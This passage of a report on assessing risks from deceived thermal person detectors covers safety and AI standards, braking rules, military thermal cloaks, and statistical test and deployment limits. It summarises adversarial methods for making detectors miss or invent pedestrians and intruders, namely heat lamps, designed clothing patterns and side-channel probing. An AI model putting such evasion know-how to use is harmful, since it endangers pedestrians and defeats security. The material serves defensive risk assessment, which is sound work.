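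*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* recommends assessing deliberate infrared manipulation as a cybersecurity risk and using ISO 21448 to assess natural weaknesses in perception and the side effects of defenses. The fix for lens reflections would then need both assessments, because it blocks an attack but might also darken a real pedestrian. The survey doesn't claim that the standards already list such attacks.

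The choice of standard matters because the two standards use different ways to estimate likelihood. In an invented example, a hot exhaust happens to hide a pedestrian once every 10 million km. A fleet of 500 cars that each cover 20,000 km a year would meet this situation about once a year, and the carmaker might accept the risk under ISO 21448. But someone who creates the situation on purpose can repeat it any night, so the rate at which it happens by chance doesn't indicate how dangerous it is.

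Under ISO/SAE 21434, carmakers instead rate how feasible an attack is. One common method is based on the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity the attacker needs. The lamp in the experiments was inexpensive and much of the necessary knowledge was public, so the attack would probably rate as fairly feasible, with opportunity as the main obstacle. A carmaker with a separate team for each standard could still end up with neither rating if each team thinks the other is responsible for the problem.

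### What an ASIL-B rating covers

Teledyne FLIR OEM claims an ASIL-B rating for its Tura camera. The rating does not mean the camera is protected against attack, though a buyer could easily think it does. FenderBender's article on the camera's launch mentions no independent certificate and no test under attack.

An Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) runs from A, the least demanding, to D. Engineers derive it by scoring a possible malfunction on three scales: how badly it could injure someone (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it would matter (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The standard sets the level with a table that matches the sum of these scores, with 7 giving ASIL A, 8 B, 9 C and 10 D. For example, a failure that could kill (3) and that nobody could easily avoid (3), but that matters only in uncommon situations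 (2), scores 8 and calls for ASIL B.

The rating then determines how carefully engineers have to develop the part and how many of its hardware faults they have to catch. One measure is

single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of uncaught dangerous faults) / (total fault rate)

where both rates cover only hardware that matters for safety. The target for ASIL B is at least 90%. If a camera had 500 such faults per billion hours, an invented figure, and 40 of them were dangerous and escaped its self-checks, the metric would be 1 − 40/500, or 92%, and the camera would meet the target.

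A camera could score 99% and still fail to show a pedestrian when a hot object enters the view, because the metric covers only component faults. A carmaker can still use the rating as evidence that the camera will usually detect its own broken circuits instead of passing on a corrupt image. The rating doesn't measure how many people a detector will find in the images, with or without an attacker.

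The Tura's other credentials have similar limits. Its enclosure's IP6K9K rating covers protection against dust and high-pressure water, and AEC-Q qualification covers how well electronic components withstand stresses such as heat, cold and humidity. The company also says the camera "supports" the US braking standard, FMVSS 127, but that standard applies to whole vehicles, so no camera can meet it alone.

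### What the US braking standard tests

FMVSS 127 is the first US safety standard to require automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, issued it in May 2024 and amended it that November. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), braking for pedestrians must operate at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. In the track tests, the car must not touch the pedestrian mannequin.

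The pedestrian tests take place in daylight and in darkness, and the dark runs use both low and high beams. The tests are demanding for cars that rely on visible light, as the Honda and Mazda results showed. They suit thermal cameras less well because a mannequin has no body heat. Unless the testers warm it, the mannequin is at about air temperature, which makes it more like a cold casualty than a living pedestrian.

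Two further tests check for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. In both, the automatic system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking, or about 2.5 m/s². These tests cover known causes of needless braking in radar and camera systems. Neither includes a hot object or a false human shape, so a car could pass both and still stop for a dark patch left by calibration.

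The standard also requires the car to warn the driver when the braking system malfunctions or can no longer perform as required, even if the only cause is an obstructed sensor, such as a lens covered in mud. A heat source doesn't obstruct the camera, and the car can't warn the driver about a loss of contrast it hasn't detected. Carmakers asked NHTSA in 2024 for a procedure to test this requirement. NHTSA refused, but its latest proposal would add one.

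That proposal would also move the deadline to September 1, 2031 for major carmakers and September 1, 2032 for small ones, according to NHTSA's press release of November 24, 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite its title, the release describes a proposed rule, which is open for comment for 60 days after publication. Until NHTSA adopts a final rule, the deadlines remain September 1, 2029 and September 1, 2030.

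The carmakers' trade group Alliance for Automotive Innovation also sued over the standard in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month at the government's request, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the extension "an unnecessary delay", according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

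The main technical dispute is whether cars can avoid contact every time. The Alliance wanted a car to pass if it avoided the target in, for example, five of seven runs. A hypothetical car with a one-in-five chance of hitting the mannequin in each run would pass that test about 85% of the time, but would complete all seven runs without contact only 21% of the time. The Alliance also argued that only one car in NHTSA's 2023 research had avoided a vehicle ahead at every test speed and in every scenario, and that even this car didn't do so in every run of the hardest test. NHTSA rejected the request in November 2024, pointing out that a car it tested had been able to meet the requirements without being designed to.

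NHTSA now says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" and that model year 2025 cars still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In 2024 it cited IIHS tests in which the share of vehicles that always avoided a stationary target at 70 km/h rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. Both can be true because the target in those tests was a vehicle, not a pedestrian in the dark. But NHTSA's current statement weakens the case for delaying the whole standard, because much of the difficulty seems to lie in particular tests.

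Needless braking is the other reason for caution. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking trade article, describes a federal investigation of certain Freightliner trucks, open since May 2023. It began with 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle in the road, and some of the trucks stopped completely in their lane. NHTSA has asked for data on such events as part of its proposal. Those data could provide the baseline that the crash records discussed earlier lack, at least for cars without thermal cameras.

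A later deadline would also weaken one commercial reason to fit thermal cameras, since Teledyne FLIR OEM promotes the Tura partly as a way to pass the night tests. In a separate notice, NHTSA (2025) postponed new pedestrian braking tests in its consumer rating program from model year 2026 to 2027, so buyers will also have to wait longer for official ratings.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

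FMVSS 127 covers a function that assists a driver. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for vehicles that drive themselves, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. One is a UN Regulation, numbered 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules. This regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, and a country that applies it can approve vehicles and recognize approvals from other countries. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the US can use as a basis for their own rules.

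Both rely on a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global text requires the maker to run a safety management system, to test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to monitor and report on its safety after it goes on sale. The maker must show that the system can safely perform the whole task of driving.

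That duty is broad enough to include driving past a hot object, whoever put it there. In practice, hot objects will come up only if the maker lists them as a hazard or the authority asks about them. Monitoring after sale could reveal attacks that testing missed, but only if the vehicle keeps enough thermal data to distinguish a false person from an ordinary sensor fault. Draft guidance on the rules adds explanations and examples but no new obligations.

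New UN Regulations normally take effect some months after adoption, once governments have had time to object, so in late 2026 nobody has yet seen how authorities will apply this one. The FIA, which represents motoring organizations, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

### What the EU AI Act adds

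Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both natural and adversarial failures. High-risk AI systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by their surroundings. Backup systems are one way to achieve this. The systems must also be resilient against people who try to change their output by exploiting their weaknesses. The article lists adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, among these attacks. A maker subject to Article 15 therefore couldn't dismiss a failure caused by a heat source on the grounds that nobody had broken into a computer.

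The article sets no minimum detection rate, however. Makers have to declare their system's accuracy and how they measured it, and the protection they provide has to be appropriate to the risks. Declaring an average precision (AP) of 0.9 might meet the accuracy requirement, but a buyer couldn't tell from that figure how many people the system misses on a hot night. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details, and slow progress on them was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

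The Act's list of high-risk uses covers only some of the systems discussed here.

| Use in the EU | High-risk? | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector in a border surveillance tower | Yes | From December 2, 2027 |
| Perimeter camera at a power or water plant | Possibly, if it counts as a safety component | From December 2, 2027, if so |
| Perimeter camera at an ordinary warehouse | Probably not | Not required |
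| Software that sets priorities for sending out rescue teams | Yes | From December 2, 2027 |
| Person detector on a rescue drone | Probably not | Not required |
| Pedestrian detector in a type-approved car | Yes, in principle | Not directly |

Border towers are the clearest case, because the list includes systems that public authorities use to detect people for border control, whether or not they identify anyone. A maker can still argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares work for a human, but that would be hard to defend if an alert sends armed officers toward someone. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security purposes.

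Whether a search drone's software is on the Act's list depends on its task. A detector that marks possible people for a pilot isn't on it, although a missed detection could lead to a death. Software that used those detections to decide which team goes out first probably would be, since the Act covers the dispatch of emergency services.

Cars are an exception because the EU already regulates them through type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before sale. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, don't apply to cars directly, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The second postponed date, August 2, 2028, is for AI used as a safety component in certain other regulated products, such as lifts. The duties that take effect on the two postponed dates don't require carmakers to test thermal detectors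 against attacks.

### Tests for drone cameras and intrusion alarms

Official tests for drones focus on the aircraft, the pilot and the quality of the picture. In tests developed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, pilots maneuver a small drone so that its camera can read targets inside buckets. These tests let a rescue team compare drones and train pilots, but reading a target at close range is different from finding a person under trees. The US fire service has a standard for handheld thermal cameras, NFPA 1801, which covers image quality and durability but not automated detection.

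The security industry has tested whether systems detect people for longer. The UK government's i-LIDS program gave developers recorded video of staged events, including people approaching a fence, and scored how well their software raised alarms. The score combined recall and precision, which could be weighted differently depending on whether the software was meant to alert a guard or only to record events. This score is more useful to a buyer than AP because it assesses the alarms a guard would receive. But tests on recorded video can't show what happens when a heat source changes the camera's own processing.

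For perimeter alarms at nuclear sites, US guidance has used a target of 90% detection with 95% confidence. A sensor can meet it by detecting 29 intruders in 29 attempts, because a sensor that detected only 90% of intruders would have less than a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of detecting all 29. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and represent the conditions in which the sensor will be used, so 29 successes on one cool night would provide little evidence of how well it works when the ground is as warm as a person.

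The European standards for intruder alarms, the EN 50131 series, go further by describing the intruder expected at each grade. At Grade 1, the intruder has simple tools and knows little about alarms. At Grade 4, the intruder can plan the break-in in detail and has a full range of equipment. At the two highest grades, passive infrared detectors must also detect when someone covers or masks them. These detectors respond to changes in heat without forming an image, so their grades can't be applied to a thermal camera with a person detector. A similar scale for thermal cameras would have to specify whether the intruder has only ordinary clothes, a patterned garment or a heat source, and what they know about the detector.

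## What would a sound risk assessment have to cover?

Existing standards don't specify how to assess the risk from a deceived thermal camera, so carmakers, rescue services and security managers have to work it out themselves. The assessment should start with the decision that depends on the camera, then trace how a camera error would affect that decision and lead to harm. A published attack is a less useful starting point, because a carmaker can't use the reported fall in average precision (AP) to work out how many people its cars will hit.

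For any one cause of error, the expected harm is

harm per year = E × M × S × H

where E is the number of encounters a year in which the cause is present, M the chance that the error lasts long enough to change the decision, S the chance that every remaining safeguard fails, and H the harm when that happens. The assessor has to repeat the calculation for missed and false detections and for natural and deliberate causes, because each combination has its own inputs.

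### From the decision to the remaining risk

A sound risk assessment has to cover how the sensor's output is used, because that determines which errors matter. If a thermal camera only adds a picture to the driver's display, the driver still has to notice the person, and a missed detection means the driver gets no warning. If the camera can trigger the brakes, the same error can mean that the car doesn't brake automatically. Two cars with identical cameras and detectors may therefore need different assessments.

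A risk assessment should cover natural causes before attackers, because the system has to cope with them anyway. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make this argument about stop signs in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Wind blows signs over, and some junctions lack a sign they should have, so a car already has to stay safe when its detector finds none. Similarly, a car that can safely pass a pedestrian hidden by a truck's hot exhaust has most of what it needs to handle an attacker who hides one with a heat lamp.

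The assessor also has to check whether a single cause could disable several safeguards at once, which can happen even when they use very different types of sensor. The US Army has tested a smokescreen meant to block visible light, infrared and radar together, though few burglars will have access to one (Szondy, *New Army smokescreen disables radar tracking, infrared and more*, 2026).

The table applies these steps to a car at night, a search drone and a perimeter camera. The last row is a judgment based on evidence in the earlier sections, not a measurement.

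| Step | Car at night | Search drone | Perimeter camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to brake | Whether to mark an area as searched or send a team | Whether to send a guard |
| Harm from a missed person | The car hits a pedestrian | The search moves to the wrong area | An intruder reaches the target |
| Harm from a false person | Rear-end collision or blocked vehicle | Lost flight time and person-hours | Ignored alarms, or an armed guard confronts a passerby |
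| Main natural causes | Hot exhausts, hot weather, unfamiliar surroundings | Tree cover, foil blankets, cold bodies, warm rock | Warm background, tree cover, animals |
| Likely attacker | Someone who wants to stop a vehicle or cause a crash | Rarely anyone, except in searches for fugitives | Thief, smuggler or saboteur |
| Likely means | Heat source | Natural cover, insulating cloak | Cover, cloak, patterned clothing, repeated false alarms |
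| How long a miss must last | From under a second to several seconds | A whole pass, and any repeat pass | Until the intruder has left the camera's view |
| Remaining safeguards | Visible-light camera, radar, lidar, separate emergency braking, driver | Another type of sensor, ground team | Fence sensor, radar, second camera, patrol |
| Worst likely outcome | Death of a pedestrian | Death of the missing person | Ranges from theft to sabotage or a shooting |
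| Remaining risk | Attacks probably rare, but very severe if the safeguards fail | Almost entirely from natural failures | Most exposed to deliberate evasion |

Of the three uses, search and rescue needs the least work on attackers and the most on natural causes of error. A rescue service that spent its testing budget on adversarial clothing would learn little about the people its drone is likely to miss.

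The people exposed to the remaining risk may not be the ones who decide to accept it. A carmaker decides how many missed pedestrians it can tolerate, but the pedestrians have no say and may not know that the car relies on a thermal camera. An assessment should therefore record who would be harmed as well as how often, because small benefits to many passengers can hide serious harm to a few pedestrians.

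### Which attackers are realistic?

Gilmer and colleagues criticize research on adversarial examples for studying attackers unlike anyone with a reason to attack. They want researchers to state the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system, what the attacker can change, and whether the defender can respond before the next attempt. They also want at least one believable example for every kind of attacker a study assumes.

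Many defense studies assume an attacker who can make only tiny changes to an image. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where the attacker would need changes indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. A thermal attacker has even less need for subtlety, since people nearby can't see heat. The main exception is a site where a guard watches the thermal image, because the attacker must then deceive both the guard and the detector, and a strangely patterned person might attract more attention than an ordinary one.

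Their strongest objection is that an attacker who only wants a result will choose the easier method. Making a stop sign that fools a detector takes skill and may not work on the car that arrives, while anyone can knock the sign over. For thermal cameras, the easier methods include hiding behind a wall and stepping into the road to stop a robotaxi. By this reasoning, most real evasion should involve ordinary concealment, and very little should involve machine learning.

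Research since 2018 has weakened this objection by making the special methods cheaper or easier to use. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* puts the cost of the bulb board from the 2021 experiment at $5. According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, an attacker with a heat lamp can buy and study a camera similar to the target's. The universal pattern from Hu and colleagues doesn't have to be redesigned for each wearer.

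A reusable pattern matters because it spreads the cost of the design. Suppose that designing a pattern costs $20,000 and each garment costs $100 (both prices are invented). A lone intruder would pay $20,100, so using a ladder on a dark night would be far more attractive. A smuggling group that equipped 1,000 people would pay $120 each. The objection still holds for most lone attackers, but not for an organization that can use the same design many times.

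Reuse also helps the defender. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker must move first, because the defender can collect examples and train on them. The retraining experiment by Hu and colleagues supports this, since it removed most of their own pattern's effect. If someone notices a new garment, a security company could make the design obsolete by sharing images of it among its customers.

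Keeping a detector secret is a poor safeguard, even though clothing usually works best against the detector it was designed to fool. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* also covers attackers who run software on the car's own computer, for example through an entertainment app. Such software may be able to read the processor's temperature, clock speed and power use, which vary with the task. On a workstation, a classifier used these readings to tell eight computing tasks apart with 95.8% accuracy.

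That experiment didn't involve a car. In a smaller test with four tasks on the graphics processor, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.958 to 0.582 when another program was also using it. A busy vehicle computer may therefore reveal much less than a quiet workstation. Still, an assessment should calculate the risk both for an attacker who doesn't know the detector and for one who does.

### What people have done outside the laboratory

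Most available accounts of people hiding from thermal cameras come from the war in Ukraine. They describe cloaks and ponchos that hold in or block body heat, not patterns designed to evade a detector, and none mentions an automated person detector.

Shulman reports in *Плащі-невидимки та схованки* (2026) that Russian infantry have used cloaks that hide them from thermal sensors to slip between Ukrainian positions near Dobropillia. The cloaks work only temporarily because they warm up and the wearer becomes visible again. A Ukrainian battalion commander estimated that dozens of soldiers had reached the outskirts and fewer than 10 to 12 had reached the town itself. He had an interest in giving a low number, and the article doesn't say how many soldiers tried or how many wore cloaks, so a success rate can't be calculated from these figures.

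Aktuálně.cz's *Ukrajinci odhalili ruského „tučňáka“. Za bizarním výjevem stojí promyšlená strategie* describes a video in which a Russian soldier in a camping poncho is barely visible on a drone's thermal camera. The drone's operators had probably spotted him first with a daylight camera. Világgazdaság's *Könnyűszerrel kiiktatják az orosz harci pingvineket az ukránok* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones found three soldiers in such ponchos within six days, because the white fabric stood out against brown fields.

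In these cases, a second sensor made up for the weakness of the first. However, both articles rely on Euromaidan Press, so they count as one source. They also give different prices for the poncho, though both are low compared with what its wearer has at stake. Aktuálně.cz gives 1,000 to 2,000 Czech crowns, or roughly $50 to $100, and Világgazdaság gives about $200.

Other forces use or want similar clothing. Ukraine's 56th Brigade has shown its own anti-thermal suits, according to Știrile ProTV's *Armata americană caută o mantie ”invizibilă” care să ascundă soldațiii de drone*. The US Marine Corps wants 13,000 cloaks by 2027 and 61,000 by 2030, according to Defense News' *US Marine Corps pursues thermal cloaks to hide troops from heat sensors* (2026). Some cheap Russian cloaks made their wearers stand out as cold spots.

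Military use of the cloak is weak evidence about how it would perform against civilian cameras. The Marines require it to hide its wearer from a ground-based mid-wave infrared sensor at 2,000 m, and ideally at 600 m. Most civilian thermal cameras use a different infrared band, and a perimeter camera or a car usually has to detect people at much shorter distances. A cloak could meet the Marines' minimum and still leave its wearer obvious at 50 m.

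Accounts of police searches describe people hiding under ordinary cover. FOX 13 Seattle reported that a man in Pierce County hid in a thicket so dense that a sheriff's thermal drone missed him on several passes before finding him. *Mich. Troopers Use Infrared Camera to Find Escaped Inmate Hiding Under Logs* (2026) describes how a helicopter crew found a man under logs and debris in a swampy wood. Both cases were reported because they ended in an arrest. If the Pierce County drone had left after its first passes, the deputies might have concluded that the man was somewhere else.

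Smugglers at the US border with Mexico have supplied camouflage clothing on a large scale, though to hide people from human eyes. A Border Patrol spokesman told the Washington Examiner he estimated that more than 90% of 31,000 single adults caught in the Tucson area had worn camouflage. The estimate is rough and covers only people whom agents caught, but it supports the argument about reusable designs because the smugglers already buy clothing in bulk and require their customers to wear it.

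These accounts fit Gilmer and colleagues' prediction. People who need to avoid a thermal camera use plain insulation or natural cover, which require no knowledge of detectors. None of the accounts describes someone using a heat source or a specially designed pattern to deceive a detector outside research. An assessor should also search incident databases, vehicle complaints and insurance claims, and record the search terms and dates. The assessor can find an attack in those records only if someone recognized it or kept enough data to recognize it later.

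### What it means to find no attacks

If each case has the same chance r of involving an attack, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

r ≈ 3 / n

If investigators examined 300 unexplained braking events and found no attacks, for example, attacks would account for at most about 1% of such events. This is true only if the investigators would have recognized every attack. If they would have recognized a share s of them, the limit becomes

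r ≈ 3 / (s × n)

If investigators could recognize only one attack in ten, the same 300 cases are consistent with a rate of up to 10%. If they couldn't recognize any, the search sets no limit on the rate.

The NTSB's list of 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles contains no evidence about thermal attacks, because the vehicles' driving system used no thermal camera. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the absence of such attacks on the list that they account for at most about 8% of such events. Even if a car had a thermal camera, investigators would need thermal images from before the event to tell whether an attack had occurred.

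Clean driving records are also weaker evidence that attacks are rare than they seem. If a fleet covers 10 million km without an attack, and would have recognized any that occurred, its record shows only that the rate is below 0.3 attacks per million km. Showing that the rate is below 0.001 per million km would take 3 billion km without an attack, or 300 years for a fleet that drives 10 million km a year.

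The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant. Weather changes gradually, but the number of attackers can jump after a widely shared video, a labor dispute or a fall in the price of equipment. A long period without attacks is good evidence that the rate was low, but much weaker evidence that it will stay low after someone publishes an easy method. An assessor should therefore use several attack rates instead of a single forecast, and review them when methods or motives change.

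### An illustrative estimate for a fleet

The following estimate uses invented inputs. A fleet drives 10 million km a year and meets between 0.001 and 0.1 deliberately attacked encounters per million km, which is 0.01 to 1 a year. The main driving system depends on the thermal camera to find the pedestrian in 20% of these encounters. The attack causes a sustained miss in 50% of those, and the other safeguards, such as separate emergency braking and the driver, then fail in 10%. The number of collisions a year is

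10 × (0.001 to 0.1) × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0001 to 0.01

or between one in 10,000 years and one in 100 years. If the other safeguards always fail, the last factor rises from 0.1 to 1 and the result becomes ten times as high, between 0.001 and 0.1 a year.

Doubling any input doubles the result, so which input matters most depends on how uncertain each one is. The next table starts from an attack rate of 0.01 per million km, which gives 0.001 collisions a year, and changes one input at a time over an invented range.

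| Input | Starting value | Range | Collisions a year | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked encounters per million km | 0.01 | 0.001–0.1 | 0.0001–0.01 | 100 |
| Other safeguards fail | 10% | 5–100% | 0.0005–0.01 | 20 |
| Thermal camera is decisive | 20% | 10–40% | 0.0005–0.002 | 4 |
| Attack causes a sustained miss | 50% | 25–100% | 0.0005–0.002 | 4 |

The risk estimate depends most on how often people attempt attacks, which testing can't measure. It depends next on the chance that the other safeguards fail, which a carmaker can measure and reduce. More precise attack success rates from the laboratory would improve the estimate much less, although most published research concentrates on them.

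The carmaker can also leave out the attack rate and calculate how often an attempted attack would end in a collision. With the starting values, this is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1%. This figure is more useful for comparing designs because it doesn't require a guess about how many people will attack.

However, the 1% estimate assumes the attacker chooses a moment at random. Someone who waits for an unlit road could make the thermal camera decisive in every encounter instead of one in five. If the other safeguards then fail half the time, the chance of a collision per attempt rises to 1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Multiplying averages can therefore greatly understate the risk from a patient attacker.

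The same inputs can be used to compare attacks with natural failures. In the earlier invented example, a hot exhaust hid a pedestrian once every 10 million km. For this fleet, that means one hidden pedestrian a year. If every such miss is sustained, the result is 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 collisions a year, twice the highest estimate for attacks in the main example. A carmaker with these figures should fix the camera's response to hot objects even if it expects no attackers, and the fix would also help against attacks.

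An average of 0.01 collisions a year could also reflect a small chance of many at once. Plateau equalization is standard among major automotive suppliers, including FLIR and BAE, which Bhupathiraju and colleagues say hold about 42% of the automotive thermal imaging market. The researchers didn't test every camera included in that share. But if an attack that works on one model also works on others, it could spread quickly between fleets. An insurer or regulator should consider that possibility separately from the average.

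### The tests that would supply the missing figures

The most informative first test is to erase a pedestrian dummy from the thermal image in software while the complete car approaches it on a test track at night. Engineers can do this before anyone has built a heat source to attack the camera. If the car still stops, its other safeguards can compensate for a missed thermal detection in that situation. If it doesn't, the thermal camera is a single point of failure.

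Switching the camera off would be too easy a test, because software can usually detect a missing image and give the other sensors more weight. But an attacked camera still delivers an image that looks normal. One surveillance system described earlier performed worse with heavily saturated thermal video than with none. Engineers can also test false detections by adding a person to the thermal image and recording whether the car brakes, how hard, and how long it takes to drive on.

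These tests leave out the camera's own faults, so a second group of tests has to use real heat and the commercial camera as customers will receive it, not the same camera connected to a research detector. These tests also have to include the response of the tracker, planner and brakes. The dummies need a range of realistic surface temperatures, including cold ones, or they will represent only one type of pedestrian.

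The tests also have to cover the conditions in which people will depend on the system. Four air temperatures, three types of clothing, two kinds of lighting and two speeds already make 48 combinations. Showing at least 90% success with 95% confidence takes 29 runs without a failure for each combination, or 1,392 in all. A maker would probably have to use recorded or simulated scenes to find the worst combinations, then test only those on a track. The track tests need to include hot nights and ordinary hot objects.

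Tests of clothing should compare four outfits on the same people and routes: ordinary clothes, plain insulating material, a random pattern and the designed pattern. If the random pattern causes as many misses as the designed one, people may also trigger the failure by accident. Tests of heat sources should repeat the same scene with the source switched off.

The number of people matters more than the number of images. If a test has m images of each person and the results for one person have a correlation of ρ, the images are worth about

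n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones, where n is the total. With 250 images of each of eight people and an invented correlation of 0.2, 2,000 images are worth only 39. Adding volunteers of different heights and builds would therefore help much more than filming the same eight for longer.

Tests of defenses need an adaptive attacker, a test team that knows how the defense works and can change its attacks. Gilmer and colleagues cite later studies that found 18 published defenses weaker than first reported. They also suggest checking whether a team with full knowledge of the system succeeds at least as often as a team with none, as it should, because it can always copy the other team's method. If it succeeds less often, the testers haven't found the best attack, and the defense may be weaker than it looks.

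After deployment, the vehicle has to keep thermal data recorded before equalization so that investigators can distinguish an attack from a natural failure. A camera with 640 × 512 pixels, two bytes per pixel and 30 frames per second produces about 20 MB a second, or 1.2 GB a minute. A car could keep the last minute in full and one frame per second for the previous five minutes, which adds about 200 MB. The older frames matter because a false shape caused by calibration can appear after its source has gone.

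The car should save these data after hard braking, a collision or a strong disagreement between sensors. It should also save the calibration offsets, which could reveal a false shape directly. If the car misses a person who then gets out of the way, there may be no such event to trigger a recording, so the operator also needs to review a random sample of ordinary driving. Because the images record where people were, the operator should limit how long it keeps them.

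A test result applies only to the version the maker tested. New camera software can change equalization, and an updated detector can scale its confidence scores differently, so an old threshold may no longer have the same effect. The maker should repeat a fixed set of the hardest tests after every update to the camera, detector, tracker or fusion software, and should add tests when researchers publish a new method or the system moves to a hotter region.

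### When not to deploy

The maker or buyer should set the limits before testing begins. Otherwise, a team can repeat a test until the sensor passes. A sensor that detects exactly 90% of people has about a 5% chance of passing a series of 29 runs without a miss. If the team may attempt the series ten times without changing anything, the chance of at least one pass is 38%. A failed series should lead to a repair and a new series, and the final assessment should include the results of both.

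The limits in the next table are illustrative. Some are conditions that should prevent deployment, and others should restrict a system already in use.

| System | Don't deploy if | Restrict or suspend if |
|---|---|---|
| Car | It hits the dummy in any of 29 night runs with the pedestrian erased from the thermal image | A hot object causes a sustained miss on the road, or unexplained stops rise well above their usual rate |
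| Search drone | Nobody has measured its detection rate in similar terrain and temperatures, and the team would use it alone to rule out an area | It misses a team member who stands in the search area as a check |
| Perimeter camera | A prepared tester gets past all the sensors in any of 29 attempts on the weakest route | Guards can no longer check its alarms in time |

For the car, 29 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the other safeguards fail in no more than about 10% of such encounters, which is the value used in the fleet estimate. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 runs without a failure. If the car fails at 60 km/h but passes at 30 km/h, the maker could restrict it to the lower speed at night instead of abandoning the thermal camera.

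A limit on unexplained stops has to allow for chance. If a fleet averages one a month, five or more would occur by chance in only about 0.4% of months, or roughly once in 20 years. Five in one month would be a good reason to examine the thermal logs and reduce speeds in the affected area. The operator shouldn't make the cars less likely to brake until it knows that the detections were false.

A team member in the search area gives the team a quick way to check whether the drone can detect a person in that day's conditions, but the check only covers a healthy person in warm clothes. If the drone finds the team member, the team still can't rule out having missed someone who is cold or under a foil blanket. If the drone misses the team member in the open, the flight is poor evidence that the area is empty, and the team should plan a different kind of search.

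A perimeter camera that fails against a prepared intruder may still be worth using. Gilmer and colleagues describe malware detectors that companies deploy even though they expect a motivated attacker to defeat them, because the detectors still catch less sophisticated attacks. A warehouse operator could accept a thermal camera for the same reason if the loss from a skilled burglary would be small. A power station would also need a fence sensor or patrol that would stop an intruder the camera missed.
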